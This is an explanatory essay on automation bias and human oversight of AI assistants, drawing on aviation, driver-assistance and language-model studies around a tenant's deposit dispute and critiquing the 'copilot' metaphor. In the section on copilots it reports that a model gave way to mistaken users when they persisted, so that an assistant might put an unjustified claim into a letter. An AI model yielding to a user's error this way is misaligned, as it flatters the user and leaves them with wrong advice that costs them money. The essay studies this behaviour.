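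A checklist is an easier way to direct attention. In the second part of the expert study, the ten experts got a list of error types to look for, and five of them found invented citation details. Part of this improvement may have come from looking a second time, and the result doesn't show how many sound citations they wrongly suspected. For the tenant, a list of four items (country, date of the law, sum and deadline) would be short enough to use every time.

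A second model can check every answer without the boredom that affects human checkers. Its main drawback is false alarms, as with a model that marks letters. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports how often several models flagged correct database queries as defective. DeepSeek-R1 70B did so in 47% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33% and o1-preview in 7%, while two others never did. The test used only 15 queries, the differences were not statistically significant, and all of these models are now old. Still, the spread is a good reason to test a checker on correct work before installing it.

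*Beyond Accuracy* illustrates the same danger with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. A vendor could truthfully say that this checker catches almost every error, but on 100 answers with ten errors, it would flag about 62, including 52 correct answers. Its *d′* is 2.1, well above the tenant's, so the problem is its low threshold, which a developer may be able to raise. A checker that shares the first model's wrong assumption about the country is harder to fix, because changing the threshold won't reveal an error that both models make.

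People also have to use the checker's advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people performed a detection task with an automated aid whose *d′* was 3, which at a neutral threshold means catching 93% of signals with 7% false alarms. The aid also displayed its level of certainty. The combined performance was still poor, and people used the aid's information much less efficiently than pairs of humans used each other's. This underuse is the reverse of automation bias, and a designer can't assume that users will avoid both.

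Running tests is the best remedy where possible. A programmer can run generated code on cases with known results and see at once which ones fail, even if nobody suspected an error. Most of the effort goes into writing good tests, and repeating them takes almost none. If the assistant writes the tests too, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Giorgino points out that code can pass its tests and still be scientifically invalid, for example because it compares the wrong groups.

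Parts of the tenant's letter are testable in this sense. Software can check whether the sum matches the tenancy agreement and whether the deadline is the stated number of days after the tenancy ended, but not whether the mark on the carpet is normal wear.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

A charity can find out how well its own clients detect errors by planting some. One possible procedure is:

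1. Collect answers that the assistant has given to real questions, and have a housing lawyer sort them into right and wrong. Real errors are the best ones to plant. If there are too few, change one fact in a right answer, or remove one, and keep the prose equally smooth.
2. Recruit people like the charity's clients, and let them use their own phones and look things up as they normally would. The test should use invented disputes, and the charity should tell everyone afterwards which answers were wrong.
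3. Ask them to mark anything they would want to check before acting on it, and to say what is wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* calls it a "right-reason hit" when a rejected error comes with the correct objection. Without this step, a generally suspicious person looks perceptive.
4. Calculate the hit and false-alarm rates, with a separate hit rate for each type of error. People may spot a wrong sum easily and never spot a missing deduction.
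5. Record how long the checking takes.

Suppose 40 people each read 20 answers, four of them wrong. They flag 56 of the 160 wrong answers (35%) and 96 of the 640 right ones (15%), so *d′* is 0.65. They name the actual error in 40 of the 56 hits, so the right-reason hit rate is 25% (40 of 160).

Some people will catch all four of their errors, which gives a hit rate of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI from humans, uses the standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of signals. Four out of four then becomes 4.5/5, or 90%.

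One wrong answer in five is probably more than clients would see in real use, and it may make them unusually alert. But if only 2% of the answers were wrong, the same 800 readings would include 16 errors, too few to estimate the hit rate reliably. The charity could test a second, larger group at the realistic rate to see whether people's thresholds change.

To test a remedy, the charity should repeat the trial with new participants and compare both rates. If a warning banner raises the hit rate from 35% to 55% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 31%, *d′* goes from 0.65 to 0.62. Clients have become more suspicious but no better at telling which answers are wrong. The banner may still be worthwhile when errors are serious and checks are quick, but the extra hits would come with extra checking.

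The remaining comparison is between the effort of checking the assistant's work and the effort of doing the task without it. Giorgino argues that AI has made it far easier to produce work but not to establish that it is sound, and he recommends extensive automation where correctness is easy to establish. The tenant's letter might take her an hour to write. If the assistant drafts it in five minutes and she needs 20 to compare it with her notes and the law, she saves 35 minutes.

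The deadline question is different because confirming the assistant's answer takes as long as finding it herself. Suppose she could find the answer on a government website in ten minutes. Asking the assistant takes one minute, but she must then find the same page to confirm its answer, so a full check leaves her a minute worse off. She saves time only by trusting most answers. If 10% of the answers are wrong and she flags them at the rates in the trial, she checks 17% of them and spends an average of 2.7 minutes per question, saving about seven minutes. But 6.5% of all answers are errors that she doesn't catch, and if each costs her £300, she loses an average of £19.50 per question. The assistant becomes worth using for deadlines if it quotes the current law accurately enough, and links to it well enough, that she can confirm each answer in a minute or two.

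## Predicting untrained users from studies of trained operators

A charity that plants errors in a trial learns how its own clients behave. Most buyers and regulators will rely on published studies instead, and many of the best-known ones are about pilots. Pilots are trained and the public is not, a difference on which Pak and colleagues' argument partly depends. Whether this means the public will do worse with an assistant than pilots did with an autopilot depends on what the training did for pilots and what else they had to help them.

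### What an airline supplies besides skill

An airline gives its pilots several kinds of support. Each may affect a different behaviour, so a prediction about the tenant should specify the support she lacks.

| What the airline supplies | Behaviour that may depend on it | The tenant's position |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How much users differ from one another | Anyone with a phone can ask |
| Licensing | Whether users know what the machine can't do | Nobody tests her |
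| Procedures | Whether a check still happens when everything looks fine | She decides each time |
| Recurrent practice | How well people cope when the machine stops | She may have one such dispute in her life |
| Feedback on errors | Whether trust follows the machine's real error rate | She may learn of a mistake months later, or never |
| Accountability | How much effort people put into checking | Nobody reviews her work, but she loses the money |
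| A colleague | Whether someone else notices a mistake | She is usually alone |

Airline captains have all of these supports at once, so comparing them with chatbot users couldn't show which supports mattered. Laboratory studies can vary a few of them separately. The first question, though, is whether professionals who had all of the supports made fewer errors than students did.

### Pilots and students

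The closest classical comparison comes from two experiments by overlapping teams. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave false information.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a study in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire during a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots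 tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

The other experiment, published in 1999, used 80 undergraduates. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the design in detail. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. They had two five-minute practice sessions. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

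The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to flag six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, while students without it missed 3% of them. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students who didn't. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the other 12. A designer who looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid was useful, but would miss the errors it caused, which unaided students hardly ever made.

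The error rates in the two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because the pilots faced a single dramatic warning while the students had six chances to press the wrong button. A pilot might also sensibly act on a fire warning first and investigate later, although the questionnaire answers suggest that these pilots wouldn't have defended their decision that way. But if virtually all the pilots followed a false warning, the public can hardly do worse on that measure. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that professional training protects people from following bad advice, and training explains less of the difference between pilots and the public than people tend to assume.

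The equipment may matter more than training. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists. Both groups were pilots, so training can't account for the gap.

In both experiments, people's beliefs about the machine poorly predicted their behavior. The pilots knew that one message was insufficient. The students underestimated their aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A regulator whose survey finds that people distrust chatbots should not conclude that they will check what a chatbot tells them.

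However, both groups had evidence in front of them that the machine was wrong and knew how to read it, while the tenant lacks both advantages. A housing lawyer can check a wrong deadline against what she remembers, but the tenant has to find a source to check it against. Expertise may therefore matter more with an assistant than it did in the simulator, at least for people who use what they know.

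### What instruction changes

People who claim that experience doesn't help against automation bias usually cite Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. That conclusion holds for prevention, but Skitka also tested whether instruction could *reduce* the bias, and found that one kind did.

She used the same simulator with 144 students, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. She told all of them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. She told one group only that they could check its instructions against the gauges, and a second group that they had to. She told a third group that they had to check and also explained automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them.

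Participants who were told only that they could check the instructions followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those who also had the bias explained to them followed 43%. Those who were simply ordered to check followed 55%, which was not a significant improvement. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference either.

Neither the instructions nor the prompt significantly changed the rate of omissions. On average, students missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to mention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version of the study. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check, whereas catching an omission requires them to watch everything constantly. A short lesson on automation bias might lead the tenant to look up a 14-day deadline, but it probably wouldn't lead her to discover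 that a list of four permitted deductions should have had five.

Alberdi (2009) warns that organisations favour training and new procedures as remedies for apparent over-reliance, although these do not address all of its causes. For example, ordering people to look at the gauge helps those who would otherwise follow a wrong instruction without looking, but not those who look and decide that the gauge is wrong, or who look without taking in the reading.

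Training people to use an assistant well is different from training them to notice its errors, and may even do harm. In the 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received a short introduction to using it effectively. On the task beyond the model's abilities, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with about 70% of those with AI alone and about 60% of those who also received the introduction. The introduction may have made people more confident or more willing to delegate, but the scores don't show which. A charity that plans a course for its clients should therefore test whether the clients catch more errors afterwards, not only whether they write better prompts.

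The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan can't show whether their course helped, because it had no untrained group.

### A colleague, accountability and practice

Skitka's experiment also tested pairs, in which one student flew and the other helped to monitor the display. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. People often make less effort when they share a task, and Skitka suggested, according to Aviation Today, that the same may happen when they share it with a computer. In the first student experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

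Despite this result, the tenant may still benefit from showing her letter to someone else. The second student knew no more than the first and had 75 multiplication problems to work through at the same time. An adviser at a housing charity would know things the tenant doesn't and could read the letter without distraction. A friend who knows as little about deposits as she does is more like the second student, so having that friend check the letter should probably not reassure her much.

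The evidence on accountability is also mixed. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this relationship only in a later analysis, and it may be that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. A mistake would cost the tenant her own money, but she may still not feel responsible for checking an answer she didn't write.

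Recurrent practice instead affects whether people can still do the work without the machine. Inside Science reports that Casner's team studied 16 pilots and found that their cognitive skills had eroded. The team recommended more practice, in flight or in simulators, and some airlines now encourage pilots to turn off the automation occasionally. This advice would suit a housing adviser who has begun to let an assistant assess every case, but it would not suit the tenant.

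### When drivers became supervisors

Consumer driver assistance is a useful intermediate case. When a system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, the driver becomes a supervisor, much like a pilot using an autopilot. The system still has a defined function and recognisable modes, but its users have not been selected or tested as supervisors, since a driving licence covers only driving. If the lessons of aviation applied only to professional operators, they should have failed for these drivers.

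Predictions based on trained operators mostly held for untrained drivers. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on the automation, and a design that let him disengage for so long. It recommended that manufacturers change the design to limit where the system would operate and to better sense whether the driver was paying attention.

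A larger investigation by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which ended in 2024, analysed 467 crashes involving Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

Crash investigations start from failures, so they can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, or whether they do so more than pilots would. A small field trial gives a better idea of how the behaviour develops. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues studied 20 volunteers driving cars with different kinds of assistance. After a month with a system that included lane centring, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel.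 With only 20 volunteers, the size of the increase is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the older finding that practice alone does not overcome complacency.

Studies of driver assistance therefore help predict how closely users will watch an agent that they are supposed to monitor for weeks. The tenant might read every message her agent sends to the landlord in the first few days and hardly any by the end of the month. The studies are much less useful for predicting how people will use a single chat answer, which doesn't require ongoing monitoring.

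### Members of the public with a language model

The strongest direct evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. The researchers gave participants medical scenarios and asked them to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each participant used one of three assigned language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any method they would normally use at home.

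When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models on average identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Automation bias can't explain most of this gap, since people who simply followed a model that was right 95% of the time would have done very well. Some users didn't give the model necessary details. In other conversations, a relevant condition appeared in the model's output, but the user didn't include it in the final answer.

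Classical research is little help in predicting the first of these problems. An airliner's collision avoidance system gets its data by radio, so it doesn't depend on the pilot to describe the other aircraft. An assistant's user often has to supply the data, and an untrained user may not know what matters. The tenant might describe the stain but never mention that the carpet was 12 years old. Training in the subject could make a large difference to what users report, even if it does little to stop them following bad advice. A housing adviser, for example, would know to ask about the carpet's age.

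The models in the study date from 2024, and the participants worked from scenarios rather than their own symptoms. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But when tested without users, the models already had little room to improve at identifying conditions, so a higher score on a medical exam would not have closed the gap. Evaluators therefore have to test the person and the assistant together.

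*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, a study from Aalto University in Finland, examined how well users judge their own results. Dolan (2025) describes its two experiments in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. In one, 246 Americans attempted 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored about three points higher than an earlier group who had taken the test without AI. On average, they thought they had got about 17 right, but the actual average was about 13.

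The other experiment offered its 452 participants, some with AI and some without, a bonus for estimating their own scores correctly. The AI group again did better than the unaided group and again overestimated its scores. The bonus didn't correct the error, which suggests that people weren't merely careless. In both experiments, confidence was high whether or not a particular answer was right. As in the medical study, the model scored higher alone than people did with its help.

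Without AI, low scorers overestimated themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, low and high scorers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who work without tools can judge their competence partly by what they produce, but a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's because some of the competence is in the system. For a charity, this means a well-written letter is no longer evidence that a client understands the case.

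In the Aalto study, people who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI. Still, together with the Boston Consulting Group result, it is a reason to doubt that general "AI literacy" will make users more careful.

Few studies compare experts and novices directly. Expertise made no significant difference in the simulated rescue task. In the West Point study, both groups relied too little on AI advice, so a prediction that the public will rely too heavily on an assistant can also be wrong.

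### Where the lay user has an easier job

Some differences between a pilot and the tenant work in her favor. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. The students in Skitka's simulator had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while they steered with a joystick, whereas the tenant can leave a draft letter until the next morning. She should therefore find it easier to check. But people who have time to check may not use it. The Aalto participants didn't have to steer while they worked, and most of them still pasted in the question and accepted the answer without much challenge.

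The tenant can also ask the assistant which country's rules it is using. An operator can't question an engine alarm this way. Follow-up questions help most when she knows what to ask, and many people in the medical study evidently didn't, although they were free to continue the conversation.

Untrained users can choose not to use the assistant. Participants in the Aalto study had no such choice, so the study may overstate the errors of people who would normally consult AI only when it suited the task. But people choose well only if they can tell when they need help, and the participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

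Published results are also harder to interpret when people choose whether to use the AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 physicians, bases its main analysis on whether the researchers assigned AI help. It treats a comparison by actual use as exploratory, because a physician's skill and the difficulty of the case may both affect whether the physician uses the AI. The same problem arises when a vendor reports that customers who use its assistant win more disputes. The assistant may have helped them, or organised people with good evidence may have been more likely to use it.

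The tenant has less at stake than a pilot, since she risks only a deposit. Each error therefore does less harm, but she also has less reason to check the assistant's answers, so the lower stakes don't support a prediction of fewer errors. The stakes also aren't always low, since users can ask the same assistant about chest pain.

### Predictions for untrained users

The table lists a verdict on whether each classical finding applies to members of the public who use an assistant. If the verdict is "Untested", a designer has reason to run a trial and shouldn't assume that the effect will appear or that it won't.

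| Classical finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice even when they could check it | Transfers | Pilots and students did it with cockpit aids, and so did some of the Aalto participants with ChatGPT |
| People with a mostly reliable aid do better than people without one | Transfers with a changed size | The gain was about three points in 20 on logic problems, but people with a model did no better than the control group on medical scenarios |
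| Skills fade without practice | Transfers with a changed size | People did worse at fractions after losing GPT-5, but the tenant has no skill in deposit disputes to lose |
| People miss what the machine fails to mention | Untested | The main trials with assistants have planted wrong answers, not missing ones |
| People monitor less as they get used to the machine | Untested | Drivers did so within a month, but there seems to be no comparable trial with people supervising a personal agent |
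| Explaining automation bias reduces wrong actions but not omissions | Untested | The consultants' introduction to GPT-4 taught effective use, which is a different lesson |
| A second person doesn't reduce errors | Untested | The student partners had no extra knowledge, whereas a housing adviser would |
| People who feel accountable check more | Untested | The evidence from pilots is a correlation, and imposed accountability had no significant effect |

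## Choosing the assistant's role and the copilot metaphor

Pilots learn in training what their machines can and can't do, but someone opening an assistant for the first time has little to go on except its name and a line or two of advertising. The best-known of these names, "copilot", comes from aviation, as does much of the research on automation, and it implies more than most people who use it probably realise.

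The copilot metaphor is older than the products that use it. Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, recalls that the researcher Mark Weiser attacked it in 1992 at an MIT event on software agents. GitHub named its code-suggestion tool Copilot in 2021, and its owner, Microsoft, extended the name to chat and office software in 2023. *Imposing AI* (2025), a critical study of how companies promote AI features, lists Copilot with other names taken from working life, such as Companion, Analyst and Assistant. According to the study, companies present these products as subordinates available for any task a user can type.

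### The case for the name

Sellen and Horvitz, both Microsoft researchers, defend the metaphor in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a 2023 preprint that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2024. Their main point is that the human remains the pilot, who makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the AI's tasks, and bears final responsibility. The AI has a well-defined supporting role, in which it works under direction, talks fluently with the pilot, helps monitor the situation and takes over tasks when needed.

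They draw four lessons from aviation and process control, concerning automation bias, the difficulty of taking over after losing track of a process, fading skills, and poor vigilance. Airlines inject faults into simulator sessions so that pilots keep practising diagnosing them. People are bad at watching for rare events. In a classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour.

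Sellen and Horvitz advise designers to keep users active in the work, make clear that the human is in charge, and let users decide how closely to supervise. They concede that human oversight doesn't always improve the result, since machines are more accurate at some diagnostic tasks. But oversight does at least establish who is accountable.

The lesson about vigilance matters for an agent that writes to the landlord for weeks, but not for a letter the tenant can read in a few minutes.

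A pilot's essay in Air Facts Journal (2023) advises pilots to stay in command by tracking both what the aircraft is doing and what the automation is doing, and to take control at once if the two don't match. Similarly, if the tenant knows that her landlord has offered half the money, but the agent's log shows that it is still waiting for a reply, she should stop the agent before investigating the mismatch.

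The copilot metaphor is useful as a reminder of who is in command, but less useful as a warning against leaving the machine alone. On long flights, a captain can go and sleep because the other pilots are qualified to fly the plane. Someone who took "copilot" literally could reasonably conclude that an agent doesn't need watching.

Telling users that they are in command can also put the blame on them. In both Boeing 737 Max crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and Boeing had left this software out of the manual before the first crash. The Air Facts essay nevertheless attributes both crashes to pilots who ceded too much authority to the automation. Sellen and Horvitz note that people tend to take the blame even when the system is badly designed. Calling the tenant "the pilot" does not give her the means to spot a wrong deadline, but she may still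 be blamed for missing it.

### What a human copilot does

An airline crew normally consists of a captain and a first officer, whom most passengers call the copilot. *There's something in the water* (2025), a blog post responding to Litt, points out that pilots now speak of the pilot who is flying and the pilot who is not, because both have active duties. Many airlines call the latter the "pilot monitoring". The captain and first officer usually take turns flying, so either may be monitoring, but the captain remains in command throughout.

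The table compares a first officer's work with what the assistant does for the tenant.

| What a copilot does | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a licence for the job | Nobody has certified it to advise on tenancy law where she lives | Absent |
| Can fly the aircraft alone | An agent can continue the correspondence without her, though nobody has shown that it does so safely | Present in an agent |
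| Alternates between flying and monitoring | It writes and she monitors, almost every time | Reversed |
| Cross-checks against separate instruments | It checks its draft using the same assumptions that produced it | Absent |
| Challenges the captain | It can tell her that she is wrong, but may give way if she insists | Present but weak |
| Shares the danger | It loses nothing if she loses her deposit | Absent |

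The copilot metaphor is most misleading about monitoring, which is about half of a copilot's job but which most products leave to the user. A monitoring pilot could do the other pilot's work and has instruments to check it with, whereas the tenant can't do the work she is monitoring and often has nothing to compare it with.

She can reverse the roles again by writing the letter herself and asking the assistant to check it. She knows what happened in the flat, and the assistant probably knows more about the law. Sellen and Horvitz recommend considering when AI should monitor people instead of the other way round, and give spelling and grammar checkers as an example. They also cite research showing that people may decide differently if they see a machine's advice before making their own judgment rather than after. The tenant could therefore write down what she is owed and why before she opens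 the app. The assistant can still raise false alarms, but she would have her own version to compare with its objections.

It is harder to design an assistant that challenges its user as a copilot should challenge a captain. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway at Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the KLM captain as a contributing factor. Sellen and Horvitz use the accident to warn against too much deference, but they also call the copilot "subservient" and want a clear hierarchy with the human at the top. These positions are compatible only if the assistant obeys its user but also objects when the user is wrong. Most of their design advice is about getting people to question the assistant, and little of it covers how to make the assistant raise objections.

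Current models may be too deferential for this part of the job. A copilot who gives way to an insistent captain fails when the captain most needs a second opinion. In the tests described in *Correction or Manipulation?*, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way to mistaken users much more often when they persisted. If the tenant keeps insisting that her landlord must pay for her removal van, the assistant may eventually put the claim in her letter.

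The last difference concerns responsibility. A first officer has a strong reason to point out a mistake, because ignoring it may be fatal to them. An assistant takes no such risk, and people may hold its human partner more responsible than they would if the partner were working with another person. In one of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 602 people judged wrongdoing or mistakes in the processing of bank loans. When the harm was serious, they rated the human's responsibility at about 66 out of 100 if the teammate was an AI and about 51 if it was a person.

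Designers and developers describe the uncertainty that comes before such a judgment. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a user-experience researcher says that once a model starts to feel like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some participants delayed or avoided using capable systems for this reason, though they were happy to treat a model as a teammate when brainstorming. Together, the two studies suggest that nobody is sure who is responsible until something goes wrong, and then most of the blame goes to the person.

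### Copilots and autopilots

An autopilot is equipment that pursues a target without any information about why the pilot chose it, whereas a copilot is a person who knows where the flight is going and can object to the target. People often merge the two when they talk about products. Litt, for example, describes an autopilot as close to a "virtual copilot".

The name "copilot" suggests a colleague, but the research behind the warnings is mostly about automation. All four of Sellen and Horvitz's lessons concern people and automation, and the Tenerife accident is their only case about a human copilot. The Air Facts essay also compares AI to a new copilot but draws mainly on autopilots and other cockpit systems.

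Research on autopilots is the better guide for an agent. If the tenant tells the agent to recover £900 by the end of the month and then leaves it to work, she may lose track of what it is doing, much as a pilot can with an autopilot. Research on airline crews would be more relevant to a product that reads her letter and raises objections. A buyer can tell which comparison applies by asking who acts and who checks, whatever the product is called.

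### Whether a name changes behaviour

The best-known experiment, reported in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), predates today's assistants. Participants planned a trip with a bot that was described to them as modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, or was not described at all. Hidden human operators, who didn't know which description each participant had seen, wrote all the bot's replies.

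The 140 participants expected more from the bots with competent-sounding descriptions but liked them less afterwards. Their willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.25 out of 5 after a description that suggested low competence and 3.42 after one that suggested high competence, probably because people judge a product against what they expected. In another study, however, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more interested in trying bots that sounded competent. They conclude that a flattering description may attract users who later leave. If "copilot" suggests a trained professional, it could have both effects, though the studies didn't test that word.

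Two later experiments used real language models and looked at behaviour as well as opinions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. The descriptions affected people's opinions of the model, and using it for three tasks reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

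The descriptions also affected how people worked. When inventing humorous acronyms, people who thought they had a stronger model gave it more orders and collaborated with it less. Their final answers were about twice as similar to the model's own wording. But the quality of the results depended on the actual model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

This last result is reassuring for the tenant's letter but not for her deadline. Morabito and colleagues point out that when a person can only accept or reject advice, any effect on trust also changes whether the final answer is right. Their tasks were closer to drafting, where the model's output is usable however the user treats it. GPT-5 marked the results and agreed only modestly with human markers, though about as well as they agreed with each other. The study also tested the effect of claims about capability, which may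 differ from the effect of a role's name.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing roles. Participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe that models have thoughts, intentions and similar capacities. Those who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 out of 7). Presenting models as tools didn't make people more cautious, even though "tool" may sound like the modest choice.

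In the second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious model. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. Overall, people agreed with the model about 75% of the time, with no significant difference between the roles presented in the videos. The machine video did make people less likely to accept answers that contradicted themselves. Those who had seen it accepted 57% of these answers, compared with an average of 62% across all groups.

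That benefit is small, and it came from errors that people could find by reading carefully. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the machine video also helped people reject consistent but wrong answers, such as a deadline taken from another country's law. The experiments so far suggest that a role changes what people think of an assistant more than how much they rely on it. None of them tested the word "copilot" or ran long enough to show whether the effects last.

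### Other ways to describe the assistant

Litt prefers the metaphor of a head-up display (HUD) to that of a copilot. A HUD projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. To help pilots avoid collisions, Weiser had wanted a cockpit that made them aware of nearby aircraft, rather than a copilot that shouted instructions. Litt's everyday example is a spellchecker, which underlines mistakes without starting a conversation. He also describes asking AI to build a display of how his program was running, which helped him understand the program beyond the bug he wanted to fix.

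A product of this kind could monitor the tenant's letter while she writes it, underlining a sentence that admits to the stain or showing the dates of the tenancy beside the deadline in the letter. Spellcheckers are also Sellen and Horvitz's example of AI that monitors people, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

Airliners now have both of Weiser's options, a display of nearby traffic and the collision avoidance system's spoken instructions. The display helps pilots understand the situation, and the instructions help when they have no time to. The tenant might likewise want a timeline for most of the dispute and a blunt warning on the day before her claim expires. Litt, who doesn't think HUDs are always better, suggests delegating routine, predictable work and giving experts better instruments for the rest. That leaves out people like the tenant, who has an unusual problem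 and isn't an expert.

Another option is to treat the assistant as a junior colleague. The Air Facts essay compares AI to a hardworking intern who needs constant direction, which rightly suggests that someone must review the work. But the comparison assumes that the supervisor knows more than the intern, and the tenant knows less about deposits than the assistant does. A polished letter is also fairly good evidence that an intern understood the task, but it is weaker evidence for an assistant, which can write just as well about the wrong country's law.

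In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that it is misleading to compare a language model to either a machine or a colleague. Ordinary software either works or doesn't, whereas a language model may get the same request right only some of the time. People then start thinking of it as a coworker, and are surprised when it fails at something a coworker would find easy. Several of their examples, such as counting the letters in a word, come from older models, but this fits their warning that the boundary between what models can and can't do keeps moving.

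One proposal is a framework with three layers instead of a new name for the assistant. The system layer covers how a model produces its output and why this varies. The collaboration layer covers how the user and the model divide the work. The metacognitive layer covers how fluent language and metaphors influence the user's judgment. Seven practices follow from these layers, including asking a question in two different ways, asking the model for the case against its answer, and restarting a long conversation from a short summary.

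These practices would suit the tenant's question about whether her case is strong, and the restart would help if the assistant were still playing her landlord's lawyer. But a model that is consistently wrong will give the same wrong deadline for both wordings of a question. The framework also requires users to keep monitoring their own thinking, which seems optimistic given how badly people sustain attention. Saßmannshausen and Wagener present the practices as hypotheses that still need testing.

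The table compares the alternatives on the same six duties. For the framework, it shows what the user would do.

| Duty | Junior colleague | Tool | Head-up display | Three-layer framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven competence | Still learning | For a defined job | For a defined job | Verify the output each time |
| Works alone | Under review | No | No | Choose how to divide each task |
| Alternates between doing and monitoring | Sometimes | No | Monitors only | Switch when the task changes |
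| Cross-checks | Sometimes | No | Shows what to check | Consult an independent source |
| Challenges the user | May hesitate | No | Only by marking a problem | Ask for the case against |
| Shares the danger | A little | No | No | Keep the responsibility |

"Tool" and "head-up display" correctly suggest that the assistant bears no personal risk, but they also suggest a defined function, which a general-purpose assistant doesn't have. "Junior colleague" better conveys the need for review but gives a less accurate idea of who has the expertise. No name will fit all four of the tenant's requests, so a designer would do better to name each function. A client can tell from names like "letter checker" and "email agent" which one might write to her landlord.

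### Testing a role name

A charity that wants to call its product "Deposit Copilot" can test the name before launch:

1. List what the name implies. The six duties are a good start for "copilot". For another name, staff can ask what a person or object with that name does, what it never does, and who is to blame when it fails.
2. Check each implication against the product, separately for each kind of request. If a copilot is supposed to challenge the user, staff can write letters with expired deadlines and inflated claims, ask for help with the wording, and count how often the assistant objects without being asked.
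3. Ask people like the charity's clients what they expect, before they use it. Specific questions work best, such as "Will it tell you if your deadline has passed?" Saßmannshausen and Wagener would also ask whether people expect the same answer twice, and whether they know that fluent or friendly wording can persuade them.
4. For each expectation that the product doesn't meet, add the missing function or change the name. Then test again with new people.

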